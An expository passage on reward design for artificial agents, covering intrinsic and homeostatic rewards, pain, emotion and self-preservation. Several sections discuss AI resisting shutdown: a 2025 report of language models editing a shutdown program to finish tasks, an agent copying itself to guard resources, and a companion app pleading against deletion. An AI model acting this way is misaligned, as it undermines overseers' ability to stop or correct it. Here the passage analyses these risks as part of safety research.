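Another experiment produced something like play. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and grabbing the food at once. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested made hunger slightly less unpleasant when the agent opened a box. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. This didn't improve their score on the outer measure during that time, but they already knew how to open the boxes when the food appeared.

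Singh and colleagues found the largest difference when they compared rewards over lives of 10,000 steps in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could see a worm only when standing on it. The agent could plan ahead without limit, but it didn't remember which corridors it had already checked, and it kept expecting food where it had once found some.

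| What the reward paid for | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| Worms only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Worms, and actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms did far worse than one given no reward at all, because it got stuck. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on doing something the agent had not done recently as on eating.

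### When the benefit disappears

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether such rewards help because the agent is limited. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and they varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Because the worm was never more than eight planning steps away, an agent that planned at least that far did as well as possible when rewarded only for worms. An agent that didn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. Agents that planned fewer than eight steps ahead benefited greatly from a reward for novelty, sometimes as much as from two extra steps of planning.

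Better memory also reduced the need for the novelty reward. When the worm was hidden again, an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate about 115 worms per thousand steps. The forgetful agent ate about 75 with the novelty reward and almost none when rewarded only for worms.

In another grid, a dark room lay between the agent and its food, and the agent couldn't tell where it was inside the room. An agent rewarded only for eating worms kept walking in and coming out on the same side, and ate about 14 worms per thousand steps. The best reward penalised actions whose results the agent predicted badly and gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions. An agent with this reward took the long way round the room and ate about 90 worms per thousand steps. A reward tuned for the dark room also worked well in a grid where a powerful fan blew the agent back.

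These worlds are tiny, and Sorg and colleagues built most of them to expose one particular weakness. They also chose reward components they expected to help, so the search only had to find the proportions. Their last test used a standard problem they had not designed, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the tip's height sped up learning in every case except the one where the agent represented the arm's position most coarsely. That makes the result more convincing, but it falls far short of showing that a household robot needs curiosity.

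### Remedies for limits and records of old cues

These experiments give some support to copying human drives. An agent with limited foresight and memory can do better with many drives than with a single goal, so having many is not just a result of evolution's clumsiness. Every real agent has these limits, and an engineered one may need some of the same remedies. But the best reward depends on the agent's abilities and environment. Even the thirst penalty worked only within a narrow range, so copying human drives at their human strengths would be a poor way to tune a machine.

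Other features of our drives only record what ancestors could sense. Sweetness helped because sweet things in ancestral diets usually contained sugar. A designer can separate the two by scoring whole lives on her own outer measure while she changes one thing at a time:

1. Run the agent with the proxy and without it.
2. Give the agent more foresight, better memory or the missing information, and compare again. If the benefit disappears, the proxy was a remedy for that limit.
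3. Restore the limit, and change how often the cue and the real objective occur together. If the benefit disappears here, the proxy relied on that cue.

The novelty reward counts as a remedy for limited planning, since Sorg and colleagues found that its benefit vanished when the agent planned enough. It depends very little on what worms look like. A liking for sweetness is also a remedy, because it makes up for an animal's ignorance of nutrition, but it depends on one chemical cue. A robot's designer could keep the useful part without copying the taste for sugar, by having the robot value whatever reliably predicts a full battery.

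Engineers can instead give the agent hints, in the form of extra rewards, that never change which behaviour is best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. If Φ scores how promising each situation is, the hint for moving from *s* to *s*′ is *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where *γ* is the discount the agent applies to later rewards. A robot gains points for approaching its charger and loses them for moving away, so it can't gain by going in circles. Singh and colleagues object that such hints fade as the agent learns, and that they are not enough for an agent that can never reach the best behaviour. The agent in the worm corridors needed to keep exploring all its life. For a robot that can eventually learn the best behaviour, though, such hints seem safer than a new drive.

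A proxy reward that helps a weak agent can hinder a more capable one. If someone gave the worm-hunting agent better eyesight but left its reward alone, it would still put most of its weight on novelty and would probably wander past visible food. The general warning against rewarding means as if they were ends applies here. A designer who adds such a proxy has to reconsider it each time she makes the agent more capable.

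### How a useful proxy fails

Learning protects an agent against some changes but not others. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues simulated animals that had to keep internal levels, such as energy, at a target. In some populations, the genes set a reward for each change in an internal level, and the animals learned which actions to take. In others, the genes set the value of each action directly. When the effect of every action was reversed in each generation, the learners still reached perfect scores, while the animals with inherited action values did badly. Even when the reversals came 600 generations apart, the scores of the animals with inherited values dropped sharply each time.

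The comparison somewhat favours learning because Damoulas and colleagues scored the learners only after they had finished learning, whereas a real animal can die of its early mistakes. The experiment also changed only the effects of actions. A full energy store was always good, so the inherited reward never became wrong.

Sweetness has become an unreliable sign of useful food in two ways. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, mentions sweeteners that have no nutritional value but trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. A litre of cola does contain sugar, but most people who drink it already have more energy than they need. Better detection of sugar would solve only the first problem.

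Mammals have partly solved this problem. Mice that can choose between sugar water and artificially sweetened water drink both at first, but within two days they drink almost nothing but the sugar water, because cells in the gut detect sugar separately from the tongue and signal the brain. An engineer could copy this arrangement by giving an agent a fast cue to guide it now and a slower, more direct measurement to correct it later. This would not help with the cola, because the tongue and the gut both detect sugar, and neither measures whether more of it is good for the animal. Learning from the inner reward makes this failure worse, because an agent that gets better at finding sweet drinks moves further from the benefit that made sweetness worth wanting.

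### Letting a search choose the reward

Singh and colleagues tested thousands of rewards one by one. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that this is impractical when a reward has many adjustable parts. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaces this search with gradient ascent, in which the agent adjusts its inner reward during its life in the direction that improves its results on the designer's measure. Evolution can't do this, because an animal's experience doesn't change the drives in its genes.

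Other searches imitate evolution more closely. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents are born, learn from inherited rewards, reproduce and die. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving, presumably because agents could thrive regardless of what they found rewarding. When food was scarcer or moved from time to time, agents evolved smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than rewards for normal food. The drift barrier would lead us to expect this, because selection acts only weakly on a liking that hardly affects reproduction. Some minor human tastes may be accidental for the same reason.

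A language model can also search for reward functions. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write them as computer code, train simulated robots with them, read the results and write improved versions. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of the 29 tasks. On harder tasks they tended to resemble the experts' rewards less, and a few that worked much better were negatively correlated with them. Human intuition about what to reward a robot for can therefore be a poor guide even when people agree on what it should achieve.

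A Google DeepMind team that included Singh went further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), keeping the reward fixed and searching for the learning rule, which decides how an agent changes after each experience. Many agents played many games, and the search adjusted their shared rule so that agents using it scored higher. A rule it found beat every existing rule on a standard set of Atari games and did better than several leading methods on games not used in the search.

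The rule makes agents predict quantities that the researchers didn't define in advance. Some of these predictions rise shortly before the agent receives a large reward or becomes more or less certain about what to do. They function partly like an anticipatory feeling, though nobody copied them from an animal. This supports the view that limited agents need ways of responding to what is about to happen, and shows that engineers can find them without starting from the human version.

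In all this work, people still choose the outer measure used to judge inner rewards. The Atari agents learned to score points because the researchers counted points. If a search scored household robots only on speed, it could find an inner reward that makes them fast but leads them to knock over furniture.

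## Hunger, pain and self-preservation

A designer who scores a robot only on speed gives it a reason to go faster, however fast it already is. A hungry animal, by contrast, stops looking for food once it has eaten enough. Some researchers think artificial agents would be safer if they also stopped pursuing a goal once they had achieved enough of it.

### How a gap becomes a reward

*Homeostasis* is the process by which an organism keeps internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within narrow limits. A homeostatic drive controls a variable that has a *set point*, or best level. The urge to act grows as the variable moves away from its set point and stops when it returns.

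Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this description into a reward function. They combine the gaps in all the variables that an animal controls into one number, the drive:

*D* = (gap₁^*n* + gap₂^*n* + …)^(1/*m*)

A gap counts as positive whether the variable is too low or too high. The numbers *n* and *m* set how steeply the drive rises. When *n* is greater than *m* and *m* is greater than 1, the formula reproduces several features of animal behaviour, such as food being more rewarding to a hungrier animal. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

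reward = *D* before − *D* after

If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal whose energy store is 6 units below its set point has a drive of 36, the square root of 6⁴. Each meal adds 2 units to the store.

| Meal | Gap before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6, then 4 | 36, then 16 | 20 |
| Second | 4, then 2 | 16, then 4 | 12 |
| Third | 2, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 4 |
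| Fourth | 0, then 2 (too full) | 0, then 4 | −4 |

The animal does best to stop after the third meal. The reward from a meal also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal is 2 units short of energy and 6 units short of water, a meal lowers its drive from 36.2 to 36, a reward of only 0.2. A drink of 2 units lowers the drive to 16.5, a reward of 19.7. The animal should therefore drink first, and extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

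Because each reward is a difference between two levels of drive, most of the terms cancel when we add up a lifetime's rewards. If *γ* is the discount on each later step, the total is

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The animal can't change *D*₀, its drive at the start, so it collects the most reward by keeping its later drive as low as possible. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking reward and keeping the body stable lead to the same behaviour, as long as the discount factor *γ* is below 1. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the first and last levels of drive. An animal could then go hungry for most of its life and lose no reward, provided it survived and ate at the end.

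This kind of reward can also teach an animal to act before a gap opens. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with the drive-reduction reward learned the same response. A delivery robot could likewise learn to charge before a long trip instead of waiting for its battery to run low.

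### Goals that can be satisfied

A designer can copy this form and choose the variables. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that agents with target levels are safer than agents that always seek more.

Suppose two agents make paperclips. One earns a point per clip, so the ten-millionth clip is worth as much as the first, and the agent always has a reason to get more wire. The other loses points equal to the square of the difference between its number of clips and 100. With 90 clips it loses 100 points, with 99 it loses one, and with 100 it has nothing left to gain. Pihlakas expects the second kind of agent to rest once it has reached its targets. Even if it did something very harmful to a few people, it would be less likely to harm whole nations.

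Squaring each miss also discourages an agent from neglecting one target for another. An agent loses 100 points for missing one target by 10, but 50 for missing two targets by 5 each.

Pihlakas thinks such an agent would also resist correction less. If it takes for granted that people may change its targets, and it has already reached the current ones, it has little reason to stop people from changing them. This is the least secure part of his case, because an agent that wants exactly 100 clips could still object to a manager who wants 200. Pihlakas lists getting agents to accept new targets as a problem that needs more work. He also lists targets that the agent can never reach. Such a target would always be the furthest from satisfied, so it could take up all the agent's effort.

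### Whether language models can keep a balance

Language models could have learned an idea of "enough" from human text. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, act on it. At each step, a model read a few numbers about the current situation and the reward for its last action, then chose how much to consume. Each model did ten runs of each task, with 100 steps per run.

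| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Keep one variable near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Harvest food from a supply that regrows | One model took too little and the other too much |
| Keep two variables near their targets | Both models often pushed one variable far above its target |
| Divide a limited amount between two goods, each worth less the more the model already had | Both models often took only one good |

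In one run with two targets, the second variable was 287 units above its target at step 28. GPT-4o mini added another 15 at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept raising the amount with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325, which left the variable 10,984 units too high.

In the task with two goods, an explicit hint to keep them balanced helped considerably but didn't always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began by taking 5 of each, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on until it reached 0 and 10. It took only the second good for the rest of the run.

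The models often started well and failed later, long before their context windows were full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising a single quantity when something confuses them. Training may also have led them to add objectives together without diminishing returns. In a plain sum, ten units of one good are worth as much as five units each of two goods. If the value of each good is the square root of its amount, the five-five split is worth about 4.5 and the ten units of one good only about 3.2.

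Their other main suggestion is that a model copies the pattern of its own recent actions. This seems to fit the two runs best, because the amounts 15, 20, 25 and the pairs 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 7 are simple number sequences, which language models learn to continue. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a longer account of the experiments by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, also mentions a run in which a model stopped correcting both variables, which is hard to explain as maximising either. So the failures may look like greed without coming from anything like a desire for more.

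Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe examples but give no overall scores, so it's hard to say how common each failure was, and newer models may do better. Their experiments also didn't test the proposal that homeostatic rewards make agents safer, because the models only read about their rewards during a run, while the proposal concerns agents trained with such rewards.

### Making sure of enough

A target limits how much an agent wants, but not how hard it will work to be sure of having that much. Suppose our second agent has 100 clips in a bin and believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that a thief will take them all. Losing them would lower its score by 100², or 10,000 points, so the risk lowers its score by 0.01 points on average. Any precaution that removes the risk and lowers the score by less than that is worthwhile, such as a lock, a guard or a wall around the building. The agent can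 then take precautions against earthquakes, or against the chance that it miscounted.

Penalizing the agent for effort may not solve this, even though a small penalty would outweigh 0.01 points. An agent that can write software could use a little effort to make a copy of itself without the penalty, and the copy could guard the bin tirelessly.

Defenders of homeostatic goals can reply that the agent's other targets would restrain it. Walls cost money, guards annoy the neighbours, and a well-designed agent would take responsibility for what its copies do. These are reasonable answers, but they make safety depend mostly on which other targets the designer included. If she forgot about the neighbours, the homeostatic form of the goal would not protect them.

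A more promising answer is to give the agent a goal that ends. Someone who orders 100 clips usually wants to collect them, and doesn't need the bin to contain 100 clips forever. An agent whose whole task is to hand over 100 clips by Friday has nothing to guard after Friday. Hunger is a poor model for this kind of goal because it always comes back, which is why people store food even when they have just eaten.

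A steep discount would also help. If each day counts 10 percent less than the day before, a theft 100 days from now counts about 1/38,000 as much as a theft today. But an agent that discounted everything this way would care very little about harm it might cause in three months.

### Pain as a warning nobody can switch off

People can easily put off a meal, but the pain of a burnt hand remains hard to ignore. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks why evolution didn't give us a milder warning that we could consider and then dismiss.

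The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to develop gloves and socks that would substitute for pain in people who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. The devices measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer of possible damage. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the injury would come later. When the designers added electric shocks, patients turned the device off, did the dangerous thing and turned it back on.

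An ordinary error signal is a number that records damage or a mistake, and a planner can give it any weight, including none. Pain also records damage, but the planner can't choose its weight. Morphine can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Patients who receive the drug after pain has begun sometimes report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. The unpleasantness seems to provide most of the protection, since people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain without finding it unpleasant, can injure themselves severely.

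Gwern thinks we need this protection because our plans rest on predictions that may be wrong. A mind that enjoyed whatever its plan required would feel good running across hot sand towards water, and if there were no water, it would feel no reason to stop. Pain would keep giving the runner a reason to stop, whatever it believed about the water. People can still choose to bear pain, as when they accept a vaccination or even cut off a trapped hand to save their lives. But if the expected benefit never comes, the pain continues and eventually pushes them to change their minds.

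### Whether a planner needs pain

In 2001, Yudkowsky argued against thinking about AI in human terms. He claimed that a planning machine could use reasoning to do what pain does in humans. Suppose a robot is crossing a room, gets distracted, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. It can work out that the distraction delayed it, and give less priority to whatever drew its attention away from the floor. It can also predict that walking on the broken toe would make the damage worse, so it protects the toe and arranges a repair. It does all this to serve its goal of crossing rooms, without needing an unpleasant state to motivate it.

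He adds that a machine can learn things by reasoning that it couldn't learn from pain. After solving a problem, for example, it could improve a method that had nearly worked, whereas pleasure would reinforce only the method that succeeded.

Brand's patients are a problem for this argument because they could reason and knew what injuries would do to them, yet still ignored the warnings. Yudkowsky could answer that they had a human weakness for present convenience, which a designed planner need not share. That is a good answer for a planner with accurate beliefs, but if the robot wrongly believes that its toe is fine, it will rely on that belief when it reasons about what to do next. Gwern agrees that a superintelligent machine able to plan every movement flawlessly might not need pain, so the disagreement is partly about how good the planner is.

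A less perfect machine needs some check that its planner can't overrule, but the check doesn't have to resemble pain. Many electric motors have a thermal switch that cuts the power when the motor gets too hot, whatever the controller commands. The switch closes again once the motor has cooled, so the machine has no equivalent of chronic pain. A fixed limit is cruder than pain because it cuts the power even when saving the motor matters less than finishing the task, such as getting someone out of a fire. A designer could handle such cases by letting a person override the switch.

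### The objection from suffering

There is also a moral reason to prefer the switch. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. On his account, a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a model of itself, experiences a bad state as its own, and can't recognise that state as only a representation. Nobody knows which machines might meet these conditions, and because software is easy to copy, one mistake could cause suffering on an enormous scale. If he is right, giving a machine the capacity to suffer is wrong in itself, however well the machine works.

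Metzinger's last condition resembles the feature that Gwern thinks makes pain effective. A mind that could step back from its pain and treat it as mere information would suffer less, but it could also ignore the information, as Brand's patients did. So a designer who built artificial pain that worked as well as ours might, if the machine were conscious, have built suffering too. That could be justified if the pain saved the machine from something worse, as human pain often does for people, but only where nothing gentler would work. For most machines, a thermal switch would probably be enough.

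Replacing an agent's punishments with rewards wouldn't settle whether it suffers. Gwern quotes an argument by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the moral status of simple learning agents. Suppose an agent lives for a fixed number of steps and scores −1 for each step on which it is damaged and 0 otherwise. If the designer adds 100 to every score, the agent gets 99 or 100 per step but still prefers the same actions. If it was suffering before, it is hard to believe that the addition made it happy.

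Adding 100 to every score matters when the agent can affect how long it runs. With scores of −1 and 0, it loses nothing by ending early. With scores of 99 and 100, each extra step earns it about 100 points, so it has a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A designer who swapped punishments for rewards out of kindness could accidentally give the agent a reason for self-preservation.

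### Whether a designed agent would be selfish

Yudkowsky held that, barring accidents, a mind is selfish only if something has made it so. Selection acted mainly on individuals, so human instincts all centre on the individual who has them. Even our kindness goes first to children, relatives and people who may return it. A designer can build a mind that cares about the people around it and whose motives don't centre on itself. Yudkowsky emphasises that such a mind would have no selfishness to suppress. It would still look after its own parts when they were useful, much as he looks after his computer without valuing it for its own sake.

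The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would make AI systems selfish even if their designers had left selfishness out. AI systems vary, companies copy some more than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Those are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which usually produces selfish creatures.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that domestic animals meet the same conditions, yet breeders can select them for docility, so the result depends on what the selection favours. AI development is also much less blind than evolution in the wild, and engineers can borrow ideas from competitors. But they agree with Hendrycks that if advanced machines went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing to survive, they would probably become selfish and could be a grave danger.

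Their reply is convincing for traits that the people selecting can see, such as aggression in a farmer's bull. But users of a companion app might not realise that they keep it because it sounds hurt whenever they try to delete it. If apps like this lost fewer customers, companies would copy their designs, and self-protecting behaviour could spread without anyone wanting it.

### Surviving in order to finish a task

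An agent can also protect itself without being selfish. Very different goals tend to require the same means, which is called *instrumental convergence*. An agent that is switched off can't deliver parcels, prove theorems or care for patients, so nearly any goal gives it some reason to stay on. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded that AI systems would strongly tend to preserve themselves unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Boudry and Friederich make a case against selfish machines but leave this argument outside the scope of their paper.

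An agent that values its own survival behaves differently in most situations from one that tries to survive only so it can finish a task. For example, one delivery robot's goal might be to stay in operation, while another's might be only to get today's parcels delivered.

| Situation | Wants to survive | Wants the parcels delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The owner switches it off after the last delivery | Resists | Has no reason to resist |
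| A better robot arrives to take over | Resists | Hands over the parcels |
| It can make the last delivery only by ruining its motor | Refuses | Makes the delivery |
| The owner switches it off halfway, and nobody else can deliver | Resists | Resists |

In the last situation the two robots are equally hard to switch off, and equally dangerous if they are equally capable. But the designer has more ways to fix the second robot. She can have another robot take over, set a deadline, or make stopping on request part of the task. None of these would satisfy a robot that wanted to survive for its own sake. They also work less well for a goal that never ends. An agent that has to keep a cold store at 4 degrees always has a reason to stay on, even though its target is as modest as any homeostatic goal.

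Language models have shown similar behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models edited the shutdown program and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested stopped interfering when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. This suggests that the models had interfered in order to complete the task. Palisade later found that some models still interfered despite clear instructions. They did so more often when told they would never run again, which the goal of finishing the maths problems would not explain.

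### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed the opposite, that engineers should build machines that can be harmed and that try to preserve themselves. They argue that events matter to an organism because its feelings reflect how well its body is doing. A conventional robot has nothing at stake in the goals that someone else has chosen for it. Man and Damasio suggest making robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots can register damage in detail and have internal conditions to keep within safe limits. They expect such machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to cope better with changing surroundings.

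Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of this idea in 2022 with a network that learned to recognise images such as handwritten digits. The network's classifications affected its own learning rate, so mistakes could damage its ability to learn. When the experimenters kept changing the images' labels, this network adapted better than conventional ones, with the greatest advantage when the labels changed fastest.

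The experiment is some evidence that a network can benefit from regulating its own condition, but much weaker evidence that a machine must be vulnerable before anything can matter to it. An engineer could make an ordinary network learn faster after a run of mistakes, and if that network adapted just as well, the benefit would come from adjustable learning. The network also had only one internal condition to manage and no way to resist being switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how a capable robot would treat people who threatened its survival.

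People also care about things that can't hurt them. A retired engineer may want her bridge to stand for another century, though she won't be alive to see it. Her concern may have grown out of feelings that once served her survival, as Man and Damasio would expect, but the designer of a machine doesn't have to start from such feelings.

Man and Damasio's proposal would also give a machine a drive for self-preservation, the motive that makes shutdown hardest, and if the machine came to have real feelings, Metzinger's objection would apply too. They suggest that empathy could keep a feeling machine well behaved, but a robot that felt for its owner and feared for itself would have to choose between the two whenever they conflicted. If the aim is only for a robot to notice damage, its designer can use the soft, sensitive skin, add a repair routine, and have the robot treat a torn arm as a maintenance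 problem.

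## Emotion as control of a limited mind

A robot that treats a torn arm as a maintenance problem still has to notice the tear while doing another job, decide whether to stop, and choose what to do next. People do much of this through emotion. Some researchers think any mind with limited time, knowledge and computing power needs something similar. If they are right, designers have a better reason to build in emotions than the fact that humans have them.

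The literature describes four jobs for emotion: interrupting a task, adjusting many mental settings at once, judging options quickly, and choosing between different kinds of activity. Anger may also have a social job, as a commitment that makes threats credible, but that depends on other people as much as on the limits of the angry person's mind. For each job, we can ask whether a machine needs to do it at all, and whether a faster or bigger machine would still need to.

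### Breaking in on a busy mind

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer models of thinking pursued a single goal, while human thinking involves feelings and serves many motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) tried to show how such models could include both feelings and multiple motives.

Simon assumed that human attention works on only a few things at a time. Such a mind can still serve many goals by queuing them, but it also needs rules for ending each one, so that it doesn't spend all its time on one. It might stop pursuing a goal when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when everything it knows how to try has failed. A queue with these rules works without emotion as long as the goals leave plenty of spare time and the mind detects each need well before it becomes critical. For example,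 an animal that gets hungry a day before it would starve can finish its nest first.

The queue fails when something can't wait, so Simon added an interrupt system. A noticing process runs almost continuously alongside the main task and interrupts that task when it detects something urgent. The trigger can be a sudden event such as a loud noise, a bodily need that has passed some threshold, or a thought, such as remembering during a meeting that the stove was left on. Simon observed that sudden, intense events also arouse the body, and that people generally call these effects emotion.

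The hospital delivery robot has the same problem. If it moves at 1.5 metres a second and looks for people only between deliveries, it will run someone over. But Simon pointed out that a single processor can switch rapidly between two jobs. If the robot checks for people 50 times a second and each check takes one millisecond, the checks use 5 percent of its computing time, and it travels only about 3 centimetres between them.

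With a second processor, the robot could watch for people without interrupting its route planning, but the two processors can't both steer its one set of wheels. Simon similarly argued that parts of a mind that work in parallel and depend on each other need a coordinator that works serially. Extra speed shortens each check, and extra memory hardly matters, but neither determines which process controls the wheels. Machines with bodies will therefore still need interrupts.

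Artificial agents need interrupts, but that need alone isn't a reason to build anything like fear into them. Ordinary computers already have interrupts. When someone presses a key, the computer briefly stops what it is doing to record the keystroke, and nobody considers this an emotion.

### Changing many settings at once

Nerve cells send each other fast, specific signals. Brains also have *neuromodulators*, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, which spread through large regions and change how the cells there respond. In *Emotional control*, the physicist Gros (2011) links these chemicals to moods and emotions. An animal may concentrate on a task and act decisively in one mood, but be curious, easily distracted and quick to learn about its surroundings in another.

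Gros draws on work by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, who suggested in 2002 that neuromodulators control the settings of a learning system. Artificial learning agents have such settings too:

- The learning rate, *α*, here sets how far one result changes an estimate: new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate).
- The *temperature*, *T*, sets how randomly the agent acts. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/*T*).
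- The discount factor, *γ*, sets how patient it is about later rewards.

Small changes in these numbers make a large difference to behaviour.

| Setting | Lower value | Higher value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | At 0.1, the agent needs 22 results to correct 90 percent of an error | At 0.5, it needs 4 |
| Temperature | At 0.25, it picks an action worth 1 over one worth 0 in 98 percent of cases | At 1, it does so in 73 percent |
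| Discount factor | At 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts 12 percent as much as one now | At 0.99, it counts 82 percent as much |

In Doya's proposal, acetylcholine controls the learning rate, noradrenaline the randomness and serotonin the patience, while dopamine carries the error signal. The brain may not divide these roles so neatly, but the proposal helps explain why an animal might change several settings together. For example, a storm that strips a bird's favourite bushes can make all three settings wrong at once. The bird's old estimates are now wrong, so it should learn fast. It should also try other bushes, because the best one it knew no longer is. And if it is close to starving, it should give less weight to distant rewards.

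Gros argues that any advanced intelligence needs an equivalent of emotion. Every complex system has fast processes, such as the firing of nerve cells, and slow ones that set how the fast ones operate. Something has to adjust the slow processes as conditions change. He thinks no intelligence could choose these adjustments by calculating what would be best over its whole life, because it would never have enough information, time or computing power.

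The first part of Gros's argument is convincing, since an agent whose settings suit a stable world will do badly in a changing one. The step from there to emotion is much weaker. Gros distinguishes emotional from neutral adjustment by saying that an emotion has a preferred level, so an angry person tries to become less angry and feels rewarded when it works. Engineers routinely change a network's learning rate during training, but the network does nothing to return the rate to a preferred level, so by Gros's distinction this adjustment is neutral. He adds that the existing advanced intelligences all use emotional control, but he means mammals, which inherited it from common ancestors and so count as one case.

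More computing power would reduce this job but not quite eliminate it. An agent that could calculate the probability that its world had just changed could use it to set its learning rate without a separate signal, but in realistic worlds the full calculation takes far too long. Parallel processing helps more with exploration. A bird can't explore and feed at the same time, but the owner of a hundred robots can send five to look for better routes while the other 95 use the best one found so far.

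### Judging options before working out the consequences

Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes often do well on intelligence tests but show little emotion and make terrible decisions in daily life. When the neurologist Antonio Damasio offered one such patient two dates for his next appointment, the man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each. Damasio then told him to come on the second date, and he said that was fine. These patients can also benefit from their calm. The same man had driven to the hospital on icy roads and steered steadily across a patch where the driver ahead had panicked, braked and skidded.

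Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* tries to explain what such patients lack. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of situation with the bodily state that followed, such as a lurch in the stomach. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain either reproduces part of that state in the body or produces a substitute for it without involving the body. The option then feels bad before she has worked out why, so she can drop it and think about the few that remain.

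Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested this with a card game, the *Iowa gambling task*. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a loss.

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
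| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

In a 1997 experiment, ten healthy people and six patients with this kind of brain damage played while sensors measured how much they sweated. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the experimenters asked the players what they thought was going on. After a few losses, usually by about the tenth card, healthy players began to sweat before choosing from decks A and B. At card 20 they still said they had no idea how the game worked. Most of them eventually explained it correctly, and the three who never did still chose well. Three of the patients also explained it correctly but went on choosing badly. None of the patients sweated before choosing. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does.

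Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more specific questions. The original experimenters had asked general questions, and a player with a partial idea might have answered that she wasn't sure. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and estimate its results. When players chose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to explain the choice. Players even reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. So we don't need an unconscious signal to explain the healthy players' choices.

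Other experiments suggest different explanations for the rest of the evidence. In a 2002 experiment, the good decks had the biggest wins and losses, and players sweated more before choosing from them, so the sweating may reflect how much is at stake. The original game makes decks A and B look attractive at first, because their losses come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved the losses nearer the start, and patients with similar brain damage then did as well as healthy players. In the original game, such patients may have had trouble giving up a preference they had already learned.

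Bechara and Damasio replied that their hypothesis doesn't require the signals to be unconscious, and that the patients who understood the game still chose badly. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the most striking claim from the 1997 experiment. The game is now weak evidence that bodily feelings lead people to good decisions.

The need for quick judgements doesn't depend on the card game. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so examining every line six moves deep, three for each side, means checking about 1.8 billion positions. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further. Chess programs therefore stop after a certain number of moves and estimate how good each position is. In reinforcement learning, a rule that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation is called a *value function*. An agent can learn one by adjusting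 its estimate after every step:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the situation before the step, *s*′ is the situation after it, and *r* is any reward received during the step. If the agent loses its queen, the value drops from *V*(*s*) to *V*(*s*′), and the agent learns from the mistake before the game ends.

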